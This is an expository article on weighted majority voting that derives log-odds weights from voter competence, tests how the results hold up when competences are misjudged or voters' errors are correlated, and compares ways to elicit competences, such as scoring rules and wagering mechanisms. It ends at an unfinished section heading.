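# Eliciting voter competences for weighted majority voting, and how prediction markets avoid the need to

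## Weighted majority voting and the weights it needs

In weighted majority voting between two alternatives, each voter has a weight, and the alternative whose supporters have the larger total weight wins. Simple majority is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The International Monetary Fund uses weights based on financial contributions, and the US Electoral College uses weights based on population.

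Weights can also make a vote more accurate. If a question has a right answer, and some members of a group get such questions right more often than others, it seems sensible to give the better judges more say. Mathematicians have worked out how much more, but their answer requires knowing how often each voter is right, and the organiser (whoever sets up the vote and acts on its result) usually does not know this.

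The subject goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet applied probability theory to juries and assemblies. Scholars then forgot this part of his work until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958, according to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983).

### The voting model

A group must choose between two alternatives, A and B, and one of them is right whatever the group decides. For example, the group may have to decide whether a defendant committed a crime or whether a liquid contains a certain molecule. The model does not cover questions of taste. Before anyone looks at evidence, A and B are equally likely to be right.

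Each voter then sees a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to A or to B. It points to the right alternative with probability q, the voter's competence, which is the same whether A or B is right. A voter with q = 0.5 does no better than a coin toss. Voters are sincere, so they vote for whichever alternative they think more likely to be right. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) use this model in *Condorcet Markets*, and assume that every q is above 0.5 and that voters know their own q. By Bayes' rule, a voter who sees a signal for A then gives A a probability q of being right, and a voter who sees a signal for B gives A a probability of 1−q.

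The last assumption is conditional independence, which means that, given the right answer, one voter's error carries no information about another's. Two jurors who never speak to each other can still violate it, because the same lying witness can mislead them both. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that secret ballots stop votes from influencing one another, but shared evidence and shared habits of thought still correlate them. Treating the shared evidence as given too can restore independence. But when that evidence is misleading, voters are likely to be wrong more often than right, so the assumption of good competence fails instead.

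Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that weighted majority voting may not be the best rule when voters are not independent. In their example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with probability r. A unanimous vote must therefore be wrong. With r = 0.9, simple majority is right with probability 0.81. Following two-to-one majorities and overturning unanimous ones raises this to 0.82, but no set of weights can reproduce that rule. The example is artificial, but it shows why the results that follow assume independent voters.

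Condorcet's jury theorem applies to groups that decide by simple majority and have an odd number of independent voters, all with the same competence above one half. As such a group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 1. At a competence of 0.6, this probability is 0.648 for three voters and 0.710 for seven.

### Deriving the weight from Bayes' rule

Real groups are seldom so uniform. Suppose that the competences differ, that the organiser knows them, and that the votes are in. The organiser wants the alternative that is more likely to be right given those votes. Bayes' rule supplies the odds:

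odds of A after the votes = odds of A before the votes × likelihood ratio of the votes

The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds after the vote equal the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of these exact votes if A is right, divided by their probability if B is right. A vote for A from a voter with competence q has probability q if A is right and 1−q if B is right, so its likelihood ratio is q/(1−q). If the same voter chooses B, the ratio is (1−q)/q.

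Conditional independence now does its work. It allows the organiser to multiply the probabilities of the separate votes, and therefore to multiply their ratios:

odds of A after the votes = [product of q/(1−q) over those who voted A] ÷ [product of q/(1−q) over those who voted B]

The organiser should choose A if these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and the threshold of 1 into a threshold of 0:

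ln(odds of A) = [sum of ln(q/(1−q)) over those who voted A] − [sum of ln(q/(1−q)) over those who voted B]

The right-hand side is positive exactly when A's supporters have the larger total weight. This is weighted majority voting, where a voter with competence q has the log-odds weight ln(q/(1−q)).

No other rule, weighted or not, is right more often than the log-odds rule. For every pattern of votes, the log-odds rule picks the alternative that is more likely to be right. A different rule must either pick the less likely alternative for some pattern or differ only in how it breaks exact ties, which doesn't affect accuracy.

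The economists Nitzan and Paroush (1982) usually get the credit for the theorem, which appears in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. One of their motivating cases is a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel share a goal but may differ in their ability to see how to reach it. The game theorist Shapley and the political scientist Grofman reached the result independently, then learned that its mathematical content was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that the weighted majority rule is also called naive Bayes, a standard method for classifying data.

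| Competence q | Odds of being right, q/(1−q) | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.201 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.847 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.595 |

The weight rises slowly when competence is near one half and steeply when it is near 1. A voter at 0.9 outweighs five voters at 0.6 who all vote the other way (5 × 0.405 = 2.03), but not six (2.43). A voter who is never wrong has infinite weight.

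Two of the simplifying assumptions are easy to relax. If A starts out as the likelier alternative, the logarithm of its prior odds is added to A's side of the sum. Prior odds of 4 to 1 act like one extra voter of competence 0.8 who always votes for A. This moves the threshold but leaves the voters' own weights unchanged. Some voters are also better at recognising one answer than the other. A doctor might detect a disease in 90% of the patients who have it but clear only 70% of those who do not. For such cases, Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, divide the probability of voting for a proposition when it is true by the probability of voting for it when it is false. This doctor's "yes" then has weight ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10, and by the same reasoning the doctor's "no" has weight ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95. The organiser now needs two figures for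 each voter instead of one.

### What the weight depends on

A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, not on the size of the group or the competence of its other members. Shapley and Grofman call this counterintuitive, and their three-member example shows why. With competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.201, 0.405 and 0.847. The third member outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to let that member decide alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.70 against 0.673 for simple majority. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, that member's weight rises to 0.619. Any two members then outweigh the remaining one, and the best rule becomes simple majority, with an accuracy of 0.719. The third member's weight stays the same, but that member has less power over the outcome, because power depends on the other members' weights too. An organiser can work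 out each person's weight once and reuse it in any committee that person joins, as long as the questions are of the same kind.

(Shapley and Grofman's own printed weights are smaller, for example 0.954 for a competence of 0.9. They are logarithms to base 10, although the article labels them as natural ones. A change of base rescales all the weights alike and affects no decision.)

A voter whose competence is below one half has a negative weight. For example, a competence of 0.3 gives a weight of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, the negative of the weight for a competence of 0.7. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, points out that this amounts to reversing the person's vote, since somebody who is wrong 70% of the time is a good guide to what to avoid. He considers negative weights mathematically optimal but problematic in real life, and replaces them with weights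 that never fall below 1. Competences below one half do not arise in the signal model, where a voter who knew that their signal was usually wrong would vote against it, but they can arise in practice because people who are usually wrong about something seldom know it.

### A committee of five

Shapley and Grofman's best-known example is a committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one of the two strong members decides alone, the committee is right with probability 0.900. The probabilities for simple majority and weighted voting take a little more arithmetic to calculate.

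Both strong members are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, exactly one of them with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and neither with probability 0.01. Among the three weaker members, all are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, at least two with probability 0.648, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

Simple majority needs three correct votes out of five. Shapley and Grofman compare it with weighted voting, using the weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9. The two strong members then hold two thirds of the total weight and win whenever they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the majority of the other three decides.

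| Strong members who are right | Probability | Chance that simple majority is right | Chance that weighted majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.936 | 1 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Overall | | 0.877 | 0.927 |

Simple majority is correct with probability 0.81 × 0.936 + 0.18 × 0.648 + 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.877, and the weighted rule is correct with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

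So simple majority does worse here than one strong member alone, and the weighted rule does better than either. Members who are right only 60% of the time can improve on one who is right 90% of the time because they affect the result only when the two strong members split. The strong members' votes then cancel out, and a majority of the three weaker members is right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.5 for picking one of the strong members at random.

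Nearly all the difference between the two voting rules comes from the case where both strong members are right and the other three are wrong. The three then win under simple majority, but by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the strong pair's alternative are (9 × 9) ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96.

The weights 1/3 and 1/9 lead to the same decision as the log-odds weights, 2.197 and 0.405, on every possible pattern of votes, so 0.927 is the best that any rule can achieve for this committee. Shapley and Grofman list other sets that work equally well, including 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each of the rest. The weights for a particular committee can often be inexact without changing its decisions, but only the log-odds formula, up to a common scale, works for every committee.

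### The missing input

The committee calculation assumed five competences, but an actual organiser is not given these numbers. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, acknowledge the theorem but study simple majority instead because, they say, the competence of particular persons "often is unknown" and weighting by it is often impractical.

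Berend and Kontorovich describe the same difficulty in statistical terms. No single rule is best for all possible competences, so an organiser who does not know them cannot specify the best rule in advance. If the organiser guesses, and mistakes two of the 0.6 members for the strong pair and gives them the weights of 1/3, the committee's accuracy drops to 0.801, well below its accuracy under simple majority.

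Shapley and Grofman were aware of the objection that competence may be impossible to measure, and suggested looking at track records or combining the ratings that experts give one another. Bradley and Thompson instead rely on voters to know which questions they are more reliable on and to concentrate their votes there, but add that it would be unrealistic to expect very precise self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher David Estlund's argument that people whom a society excludes from a decision as incompetent could rightfully object, since nobody can establish competence beyond reasonable doubt. A voter with a small weight might object on similar grounds.

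If voters know how good their evidence is, an organiser can also learn it from what they are prepared to pay. A contract is a security that pays 1 if a named alternative proves right and 0 otherwise, and its price is between 0 and 1. Someone who believes that A is right with probability b expects a contract on A to pay b on average, so they expect to gain by buying below b or selling above it. Take two voters who have both seen a signal for A, one with competence 0.9 and the other with 0.6. They would vote the same way, but the first would pay up to 0.90 for the contract and the second only up to 0.60. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) interpret the price of such a contract as the market's probability that the event will happen. This assumes that traders care only about their average payoff, which the two economists find reasonable for the small sums that people usually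 stake. An organiser who accepts this interpretation can choose A whenever the contract on A costs more than one half. Airiau and colleagues proved that this choice agrees with weighted majority voting under specific assumptions about how much each trader invests and how the price forms. The organiser never has to ask voters for their competences, but the right answer must eventually become known so that the contracts can be settled.

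## Deciding whether unequal weights are worth the trouble

An organiser can use rough guesses at the voters' competences to estimate how much the choice of weights affects accuracy before asking or testing anybody. The organiser works out how often the group would be right with the best weights, with equal weights, and with weights that are wrong in some plausible way. If the three figures are close, simple majority will do.

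### A committee of four

*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a committee with competences 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, which give log-odds weights of 1.386, 1.099, 0.847 and 0.405. Any two of the first three voters outweigh the other two members. Even in the closest case, the second and third voters have a combined weight of 1.946, against 1.792 for the first and fourth. The group therefore always follows the majority of the first three, and the fourth vote never changes the result. The first three are all right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.420, and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.425, so the committee's accuracy is 0.845.

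With equal weights, at least three of the four voters are right with probability 0.675, and the vote is tied with probability 0.254. If a coin flip breaks ties, the accuracy is 0.675 + 0.127 = 0.802. Knowing the competences perfectly would therefore add about four correct decisions per hundred. That gain would justify extensive testing for some committees and no testing for others.

Suppose the organiser knows the competences of the last three voters but misjudges the first voter's. The table shows the result for each estimate from 0.5 upwards.

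| Estimate for the first voter | Who wins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.538 | The majority of the other three | 0.765 |
| 0.538 to 0.659 | The second voter with any one ally, or the other three together | 0.816 |
| 0.659 to 0.824 | The majority of the first three | 0.845 |
| 0.824 to 0.913 | The first voter with any one ally, or the other three together | 0.839 |
| Above 0.913 | The first voter alone | 0.800 |

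Accuracy changes in steps as the estimate of the first voter's competence rises, because the estimate affects the decision only by determining which coalitions have the larger total weight. Estimates of 0.70 and 0.80 give the same result for every possible coalition. At 0.824 the first and fourth voters begin to outweigh the second and third, which changes the result for one kind of split and lowers accuracy by 0.006. At 0.913 the first voter begins to decide every vote alone. An organiser who rates this voter at 0.95 therefore gets an accuracy of 0.800, slightly worse than with equal weights, while one who rates the same voter at 0.6 gets 0.816.

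Bai and colleagues prove that accuracy always has this shape and that the highest step contains the true competences. They warn that a true competence may lie at the edge of its step, so that even a tiny error changes some decisions. But such an error lowers accuracy very little, because at the edge the correct weights of the two coalitions are almost equal, so their alternatives are almost equally likely to be right.

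From their plots for this committee, Bai and colleagues also conclude that overestimates tend to cause larger losses than underestimates, and they advise organisers to err on the low side. They have an intuition for this but no proof. The table partly supports them. Overestimating the first voter by 0.15 causes a loss of 0.045, while underestimating by 0.15 causes a loss of 0.029. But underestimating this voter at 0.5 causes a loss of 0.080, which is more than any overestimate of the same voter can cause.

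The extreme cases explain the difference. A voter with an enormous weight decides alone, so the group is only as accurate as that voter. A voter rated at 0.5 has no weight, so the group is as accurate as the other three. Giving the first voter an enormous weight makes the group's accuracy 0.800, and giving them none makes it 0.765. For the fourth voter, the figures are 0.600 and 0.845. Extreme overrating is the worse mistake for everyone in this committee except the first voter, who is more accurate than the other three combined.

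### Estimates that are right on average

In practice, an organiser will misjudge every voter's competence somewhat. Bai and colleagues therefore ask what happens when each estimate is right on average, but the voter's true competence may be higher or lower than the estimate.

They first prove that the accuracy the organiser expects, calculated as if the estimates were exact, equals the accuracy the group obtains on average. Once the organiser sets the weights, the winning coalitions don't change, so the group's accuracy changes linearly with each voter's true competence, and the effects of overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose the organiser rates the first voter at 0.8, but this voter's competence is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The committee is right with probability 0.805 if it is 0.7 and 0.885 if it is 0.9, and the average is the expected 0.845.

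The organiser could still do better by learning the true competences. If the first voter's competence is 0.9, the best rule lets this voter win with any one ally, and accuracy rises from 0.885 to 0.9045. If it is 0.7, the rule in use is already the best. Exact knowledge is therefore worth 0.010 on average. Bai and colleagues' second result puts an upper bound on this loss for any group:

average loss ≤ ½ × (1 − a) × [sum over voters of d/(1 − e)]

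Here a is the accuracy the organiser expects, e is the estimate for a voter, and d is the largest possible error in that estimate. The factor 1 − a is the group's expected error rate, and it limits the bound because better weights cannot remove more errors than there are. Each term in the sum compares the possible error in an estimate with how far that estimate is from certainty. Bai and colleagues derive the bound from the worst case, in which every competence is at one end of its range or the other, because learning the competences changes the weights most in that case.

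In the example just given, the bound is ½ × 0.155 × (0.1/0.2) = 0.039, four times the actual loss. If the estimates for all four voters may be off by 0.05, the bound is 0.057, and a more complicated formula in the same article lowers it to 0.050. The loss shrinks to zero as the estimates improve. In simulations where every voter's estimated competence was 0.7, the number of voters had little effect on the loss.

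These results are reassuring, but "right on average" is a strict condition. The voters whom the organiser rates at 0.8 must have an average competence of 0.8, and the same must hold at every other level, so it is not enough for the errors to cancel out across the whole group. Suppose that three voters all have a competence of 0.7, and a noisy test rates each of them at 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average estimate is correct, but whenever one voter is rated at 0.8 and the other two at 0.6, the log-odds weights make the voter rated at 0.8 a dictator. The organiser then expects an accuracy of 0.80 but gets 0.70, when simple majority would have given 0.784. Averaged over all possible test results, the organiser expects 0.805 and gets 0.753. Only an estimate of 0.7 for every voter would meet the condition here.

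The first result also requires the organiser's errors in rating different voters to be unrelated. It does not hold if the organiser underestimates the difficulty of the question and therefore overrates everyone.

Self-reports rarely satisfy the condition. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* describes a survey of 3,388 chess players. They had public ratings and an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience, yet on average they put their ability 89 points above their ratings. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player with an 89-point advantage should score about 0.63 per game, compared with 0.50 against an equal opponent.

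If everyone exaggerated their competence by the same amount, an organiser could subtract it, but people differ in how much they misjudge themselves. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis covering many kinds of task, found a correlation of only 0.32 between the two. If self-estimates are as spread out as true competences, a voter who claims to be 0.10 better than average is typically about 0.03 better. An organiser who sets weights directly from these claims gives confident voters far too much weight.

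### Which groups need weights

As a rule of thumb, weights matter most in small groups with unequal members and least in large groups with similar members. The best weights added about 0.05 to the accuracy of the earlier committee of two strong and three weak members. In a group of 101 independent voters with competences between 0.6 and 0.7, simple majority is right with probability at least 0.98, so weights can add at most 0.02.

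Shapley and Grofman suggested in 1984 that simple majority might be close to optimal in large groups. In *One person, one weight* (2022), Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi tested the idea by simulating large groups with various distributions of skill. The best weights almost always produced the same decision as simple majority.

A larger group does not help simple majority, however, when competence is concentrated in a few people. If one voter is always right and the others toss coins, the best weights give an accuracy of 1, while simple majority gives 0.69 with four coin-tossers and 0.54 with a hundred. The case for weights is therefore stronger in the larger group in this example.

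Large groups also need weights if many of their members are wrong more often than right. Romaniega Sancho proves that if voters' competences are drawn from distributions centred on one half, the probability that a simple majority is right almost surely does not approach one as the number of voters grows. Weights that increase with competence can fix this for almost any distribution, even if the organiser measures competence with some error.

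Weights unrelated to competence are worse than equal weights. *Effectiveness of Weighted Majority Rules with Random Decision Power Distribution* (Berend and Chernyavsky, 2008) proves that simple majority is the most effective weighted majority rule when an organiser distributes the weights among the members at random. In the committee of two strong and three weak members, giving the two large weights to a randomly chosen pair yields an average accuracy of 0.856, compared with 0.877 for simple majority. But the organiser doesn't need to know much to make weights worthwhile. An organiser who can identify the strong pair three times in ten, and picks a pair at random otherwise, does about as well as simple majority.

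### When voters share their errors

All these figures assume that voters err independently. If some voters rely on the same source, log-odds weights count the same evidence more than once.

Three voters with competences 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 get weights of 1.386, 0.847 and 0.847. Any two of them outvote the third, so if they are independent, the group is right with probability 0.826. If the two weaker voters read the same newspaper and always vote alike, their combined weight of 1.694 overrules the first voter whenever they disagree, and accuracy falls to 0.700. Their two votes contain only one piece of evidence, which should get a total weight of 0.847, or 0.424 each. With those weights the first voter prevails, and accuracy is 0.800.

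The weaker voters need not always agree for this to matter. If the third voter copies the second on a fraction c of the questions and judges the rest independently, the log-odds weights give an accuracy of 0.826 − 0.126c. Once c exceeds about 0.21, this drops below 0.8 and the organiser would do better to follow the first voter alone.

With more copiers, even very weak voters can outvote a good one. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) starts with 3,000 independent voters, each with a competence of only 0.525 and therefore a weight of 0.1. Together they are right with probability 0.997, and adding a voter with a competence of 0.731 and a weight of 1 makes almost no difference. But if all 3,000 follow a single internet post, their combined weight should be only 0.1, and the better voter should decide alone. If the organiser keeps the original weights, the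 post determines the outcome, and accuracy is 0.525 instead of 0.731. Eleven copiers are enough for this to happen, because their combined weight of 1.1 exceeds the better voter's weight of 1.

Adding more voters does little to fix this problem. According to *Odds Law* (2026), when every pair of voters has a correlation of 0.1, the share of votes for the right answer varies as much in a group of a thousand as it would among about ten independent voters. As such a group grows, its error rate approaches the probability that the shared influence pushes voters' competence below one half. For example, if a misleading document does this in one case out of ten, simple majority will be wrong about one time in ten however many people vote. If the shared influence never pushes competence that low, simple majority still approaches certainty, but more slowly.

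An organiser cannot correct the weights using only the correlations between pairs of voters. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. The difference depends on how voters come to share errors, for example whether the whole group sometimes goes wrong together or neighbours influence one another.

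Strnad's remedy is to give weights to independent pieces of information instead of voters, so that perfect copiers divide a single log-odds weight between them. For less extreme cases, Shapley and Grofman propose sorting the voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating the bloc as one voter with its own competence and log-odds weight. They expect this to work well as long as correlations between blocs are small. Both methods require the organiser to know who shares sources with whom. Individual competences do not reveal this, so the organiser also has to find out which voters make the same mistakes on the same questions.

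## Asking voters how reliable they are

The simplest way to learn voters' competences is to ask the voters. A voter may give a wrong figure because they don't want to reveal their competence or because they don't know it. Payments can give voters a reason to be honest, but they don't help voters who don't know how good their own judgement is.

### Voters who only want the right answer

Suppose that every voter wants only for the group to choose the right alternative. Each voter states a competence along with a vote, and the organiser turns these claims into log-odds weights. If everyone is honest, the group picks the alternative that is more likely to be right, whatever signals the voters receive. If one voter lies, the decision either stays the same or switches to an alternative that is no more likely to be right. No voter can therefore do better by lying when the others are honest, which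 makes honesty a Nash equilibrium.

*First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) proves this for votes. Under the best weighted rule, no combination of voting strategies gives a better result than everyone voting for the alternative their own signal favours. The theorem assumes the competences are known, so it does not cover lies about competence, but the argument above extends the result to such lies.

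Under simple majority, even well-meaning voters can have a reason to hide their opinions. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, two committee members are each right with probability 2/3 and a third is always right. If all three vote sincerely, the majority is right with probability 8/9. But if one of the weaker members always votes for A and the other always votes for B, their votes cancel out, the third member decides, and the committee is never wrong. By ignoring their own opinions, the two weaker members in effect set their weights to zero. Log-odds weights based on honest claims about reliability would give the same result without the two having to coordinate.

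The honest equilibrium depends on each voter expecting the others to be honest. In a committee with competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, honest claims give the first member more weight than the other two combined, and the committee is right with probability 0.9. If the weaker members both claim 0.95, they win whenever they agree, and accuracy falls to 0.792. The first member can restore it to 0.9 only by also lying and claiming a competence above 0.997, which helps everyone who wants the right answer.

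### Voters who want a particular outcome

A voter who wants one alternative to win is more tempted to exaggerate. Claiming a competence of 0.95 instead of 0.6 raises the log-odds weight from 0.405 to 2.944, about seven times as much. If the organiser sets no limit, opposing voters can keep raising their claims towards 1 to outweigh each other.

If the organiser caps claims at 0.95, every voter who cares enough about winning claims exactly 0.95 and gets a weight of 2.944. With equal weights, the vote is a simple majority again, and the organiser has learned nothing by asking.

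The outcome can be worse than under simple majority if only some voters exaggerate. Suppose two honest voters have a competence of 0.8 and a third has a competence of 0.6 but claims 0.95. The third voter's weight is then 2.944, which exceeds the honest voters' combined weight of 2.773, so the third voter decides alone. Even if this voter follows their own signal, the group is right with probability only 0.6, compared with 0.832 under simple majority.

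An organiser who knows which way a voter leans can't reliably correct for it, because the voter may anticipate the correction. Suppose the organiser wants to choose A if its probability is above 0.5, but one voter would choose A at any probability above 0.3. The voter requires odds of only 3 to 7 for A, while the organiser requires 1 to 1, so the voter wants the organiser to treat their evidence as 7/3 times more favourable to A than it is. If the voter's competence is 0.6 and their signal points to A, their evidence gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for A. The voter wants the organiser to use 3.5 to 1, and so claims a competence of 0.78. If the signal points to B, the same calculation leads the voter to vote for A anyway and claim 0.61. The organiser could divide the reported odds by 7/3, but a voter who expected this would inflate them by a further 7/3, which would make precise claims uninformative.

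Cruder messages can still carry information. If this voter can say only "A" or "B", they will say "B" when they have a competence of 0.9 and a signal for B, because the probability of A is then 0.1, too low even for them. With a competence of 0.6 and the same signal, they will say "A". The organiser can therefore treat "B" from this voter as strong evidence and "A" as weak evidence. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) studies members who disagree about how strong the evidence for a decision must be. It shows that they never report their private evidence exactly, but sort it into broad categories, much as a vote does. Asking such members for competences to two decimal places will not get them to reveal more than these categories.

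Voters may also care about their reputations. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, analyse a committee whose members want others to see that they voted for the right alternative. In a large committee, a single vote rarely changes the outcome, but it always affects the voter's own record if votes become public. They prove that when votes are public, even a slight concern for esteem makes sincere voting the only equilibrium, if the committee is large enough and people later learn the right answer.

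This result concerns votes, not stated competences, and it assumes that everyone is equally competent. A voter can claim a competence of 0.95 without penalty unless somebody compares the claim with their record of right and wrong votes. Until the answer is known, a confident claim may impress people. Other voters may understate their competence to avoid blame, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention members who are reluctant to express unpopular views or who defer to more eloquent colleagues. An organiser might therefore publish the votes but keep the claims private.

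### Paying for honest claims

Most methods for getting people to reveal what they know rely on payments, which, as *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) points out, ordinary voting does not have. An organiser who is willing to pay can use a proper scoring rule, a payment for a probability report that is highest in expectation when the report is honest. One example is the quadratic score. A voter who claims to be right with probability r receives

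1 − (1 − r)² if their vote is right, and 1 − r² if it is wrong.

The table shows what a voter with a competence of 0.6 can expect from different claims.

| Claim | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| 0.60 | 0.8400 | 0.6400 | 0.7600 |
| 0.85 | 0.9775 | 0.2775 | 0.6975 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.6375 |

An honest report earns 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 on average. A claim of 0.95 earns slightly more when the voter is right but much less when the voter is wrong, for an average of 0.6375. For a voter with competence q, the expected payment is

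1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The claim appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = q. Lying therefore worsens the voter's expected score by the square of the difference between the claim and the truth, which here is 0.35² = 0.1225.

An honest voter with a competence of 0.9 expects to earn 0.91, so better judges can expect to earn more. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) shows more generally that when people start from the same prior beliefs, a proper scoring rule gives a higher expected score to those with more information. But a voter who knows nothing can claim 0.5 and collect 0.75 for certain, so most of the organiser's money pays for no information.

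The quadratic score is also poorly suited to log-odds weights near certainty. If the voter in the table raises their claim from 0.95 to 0.999, their weight more than doubles, from 2.944 to 6.907, but their expected payment falls by only another 0.037. A logarithmic score pays ln(r) plus a constant if the vote is right and ln(1 − r) plus the same constant if it is wrong. Under this score, the same change lowers the expected payment by 1.53. As the claim approaches 1, both the weight and the penalty for a wrong vote grow without limit, so the organiser must either cap the claims or be able to collect very large penalties.

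### When a stake in the decision outweighs the penalty

Scoring rules reward accuracy, but they do not remove a voter's other reasons to lie. Suppose a voter with a competence of 0.6 serves with two honest voters whose competences are 0.7. If all three report honestly, any two can outvote the third. If the first voter claimed 0.95 instead, their vote would outweigh the other two combined, which would change the result only when both others voted the other way.

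Suppose this voter wants A to win and has seen a signal for A. They give A a probability of 0.6, so the chance that both colleagues vote for B is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25. If the organiser pays 100 times the quadratic score, the false claim costs the voter 12.25 on average. It raises A's chance of winning by 0.25, so the voter gains from making it if they value A's victory at more than 12.25/0.25 = 49.

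A cheaper lie also works. Claiming 0.85 is enough to outweigh both colleagues and costs the voter only 6.25, so it is worthwhile for any stake above 25. With a stake of 1,000, the organiser would need a maximum payment of at least 4,000 to deter this lie, and would pay the voter 3,040 on average for an honest report. The organiser could subtract the 3,000 (75% of the maximum) that an ignorant voter can collect, which would reduce the average payment to 40. But a voter who honestly claimed 0.6 and voted wrongly would then owe 440, and many people would refuse to take part.

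Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes the more direct remedy of subtracting from the payment whatever the expert gains from the decision. In his example, a weather forecaster's relative owns a banquet hall, and the mayor will move a ceremony there from the park if the forecaster says that rain is likely enough. If the mayor pays a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the chosen venue, the payment and the benefit add up to the proper score, so honesty is optimal again. In the committee example, a voter with a stake of 30 in A would receive 30 less whenever the group chose A. Claiming 0.85 would still cost the voter 6.25 on average but would no longer bring any gain.

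Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit. The organiser must therefore know that benefit, which is as private as the competence. A rough estimate gives some protection. Suppose the organiser knows each of the voter's possible benefits to within a range 1 wide and always subtracts the midpoint. By Boutilier's bound, the voter can then gain at most 1 by lying. If the organiser pays 100 times the quadratic score, a claim off by more than 0.1 costs the voter more than 1, so no voter will misstate their competence by more than that.

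Experts may also decline to take part if they expect to get the outcome they want anyway. To persuade them, the organiser may have to offer them as much as the decision could be worth to them. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests agree with their own or whose stakes are small. Keeping the decision rule secret weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because the expert can still guess roughly which reports will change the decision.

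All these payments also require the right answer to become known. A forecaster can be scored once the event has happened, but a jury may never learn whether the defendant was guilty. A later section describes payment schemes that need only the voters' reports.

### Letting voters fund the payments

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, show how a group can reward honest reports without outside money. In their mechanism, called weighted-score wagering, each participant puts a wager into a common pot and reports a probability. Once the answer is known, a participant with wager m and score s receives

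m × (1 + s − average score),

where s is a proper score between 0 and 1, and the average counts each participant's score in proportion to their wager. People who score above average make a profit, and the others pay for it.

Suppose three voters each wager 10 and give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If A is right, their quadratic scores are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.64, with an average of 0.823. They receive 11.67, 10.17 and 8.17, which add up to the 30 in the pot. If B is right, they receive 6.33, 10.83 and 12.83.

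Reporting honestly is each participant's best strategy in this mechanism, whatever the others report. A participant who improves their own score also raises the average, but only in proportion to their share of the pot, so in this example they keep two thirds of any improvement. Nobody can profit by splitting a wager between several accounts, which matters in an online vote. Lambert and colleagues prove that only this mechanism, and variants whose payments also depend on the total amount wagered, have these properties while also balancing the budget, treating all participants alike, and helping one participant only at the others' expense. They contrast it with prediction markets, which produce a collective estimate but do not induce each person to reveal their own. With weighted-score wagering, the organiser gets a probability from each voter and can convert it into a vote and a log-odds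 weight.

However, the penalties are small because the wagers are small. With three wagers of 10, claiming a competence of 0.85 costs a voter whose competence is 0.6 only 0.42 on average. In the committee described above, any stake in A greater than 1.67 would make the lie worthwhile.

A weak voter may also have no reason to join. Lambert and colleagues prove that voters who judge the other reports by their own beliefs do not expect a loss. But a voter who knows that the others are better informed should not judge their reports that way. If a voter with a competence of 0.6 wagers 10 against two honest voters with competences of 0.9 who do the same, the weaker voter gets back 9 on average. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge the no-trade theorem, under which rational people with the same prior beliefs, who all know that the others are rational, will not bet against one another. They reply that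 people bet in practice because they start from different beliefs or are overconfident. The organiser then depends on participants who misjudge themselves or disagree about more than the evidence, which is awkward when the purpose is to learn how reliable they are. An organiser can avoid this by subsidising the pot so that even the weakest voter expects to gain.

### How people respond to scoring rules

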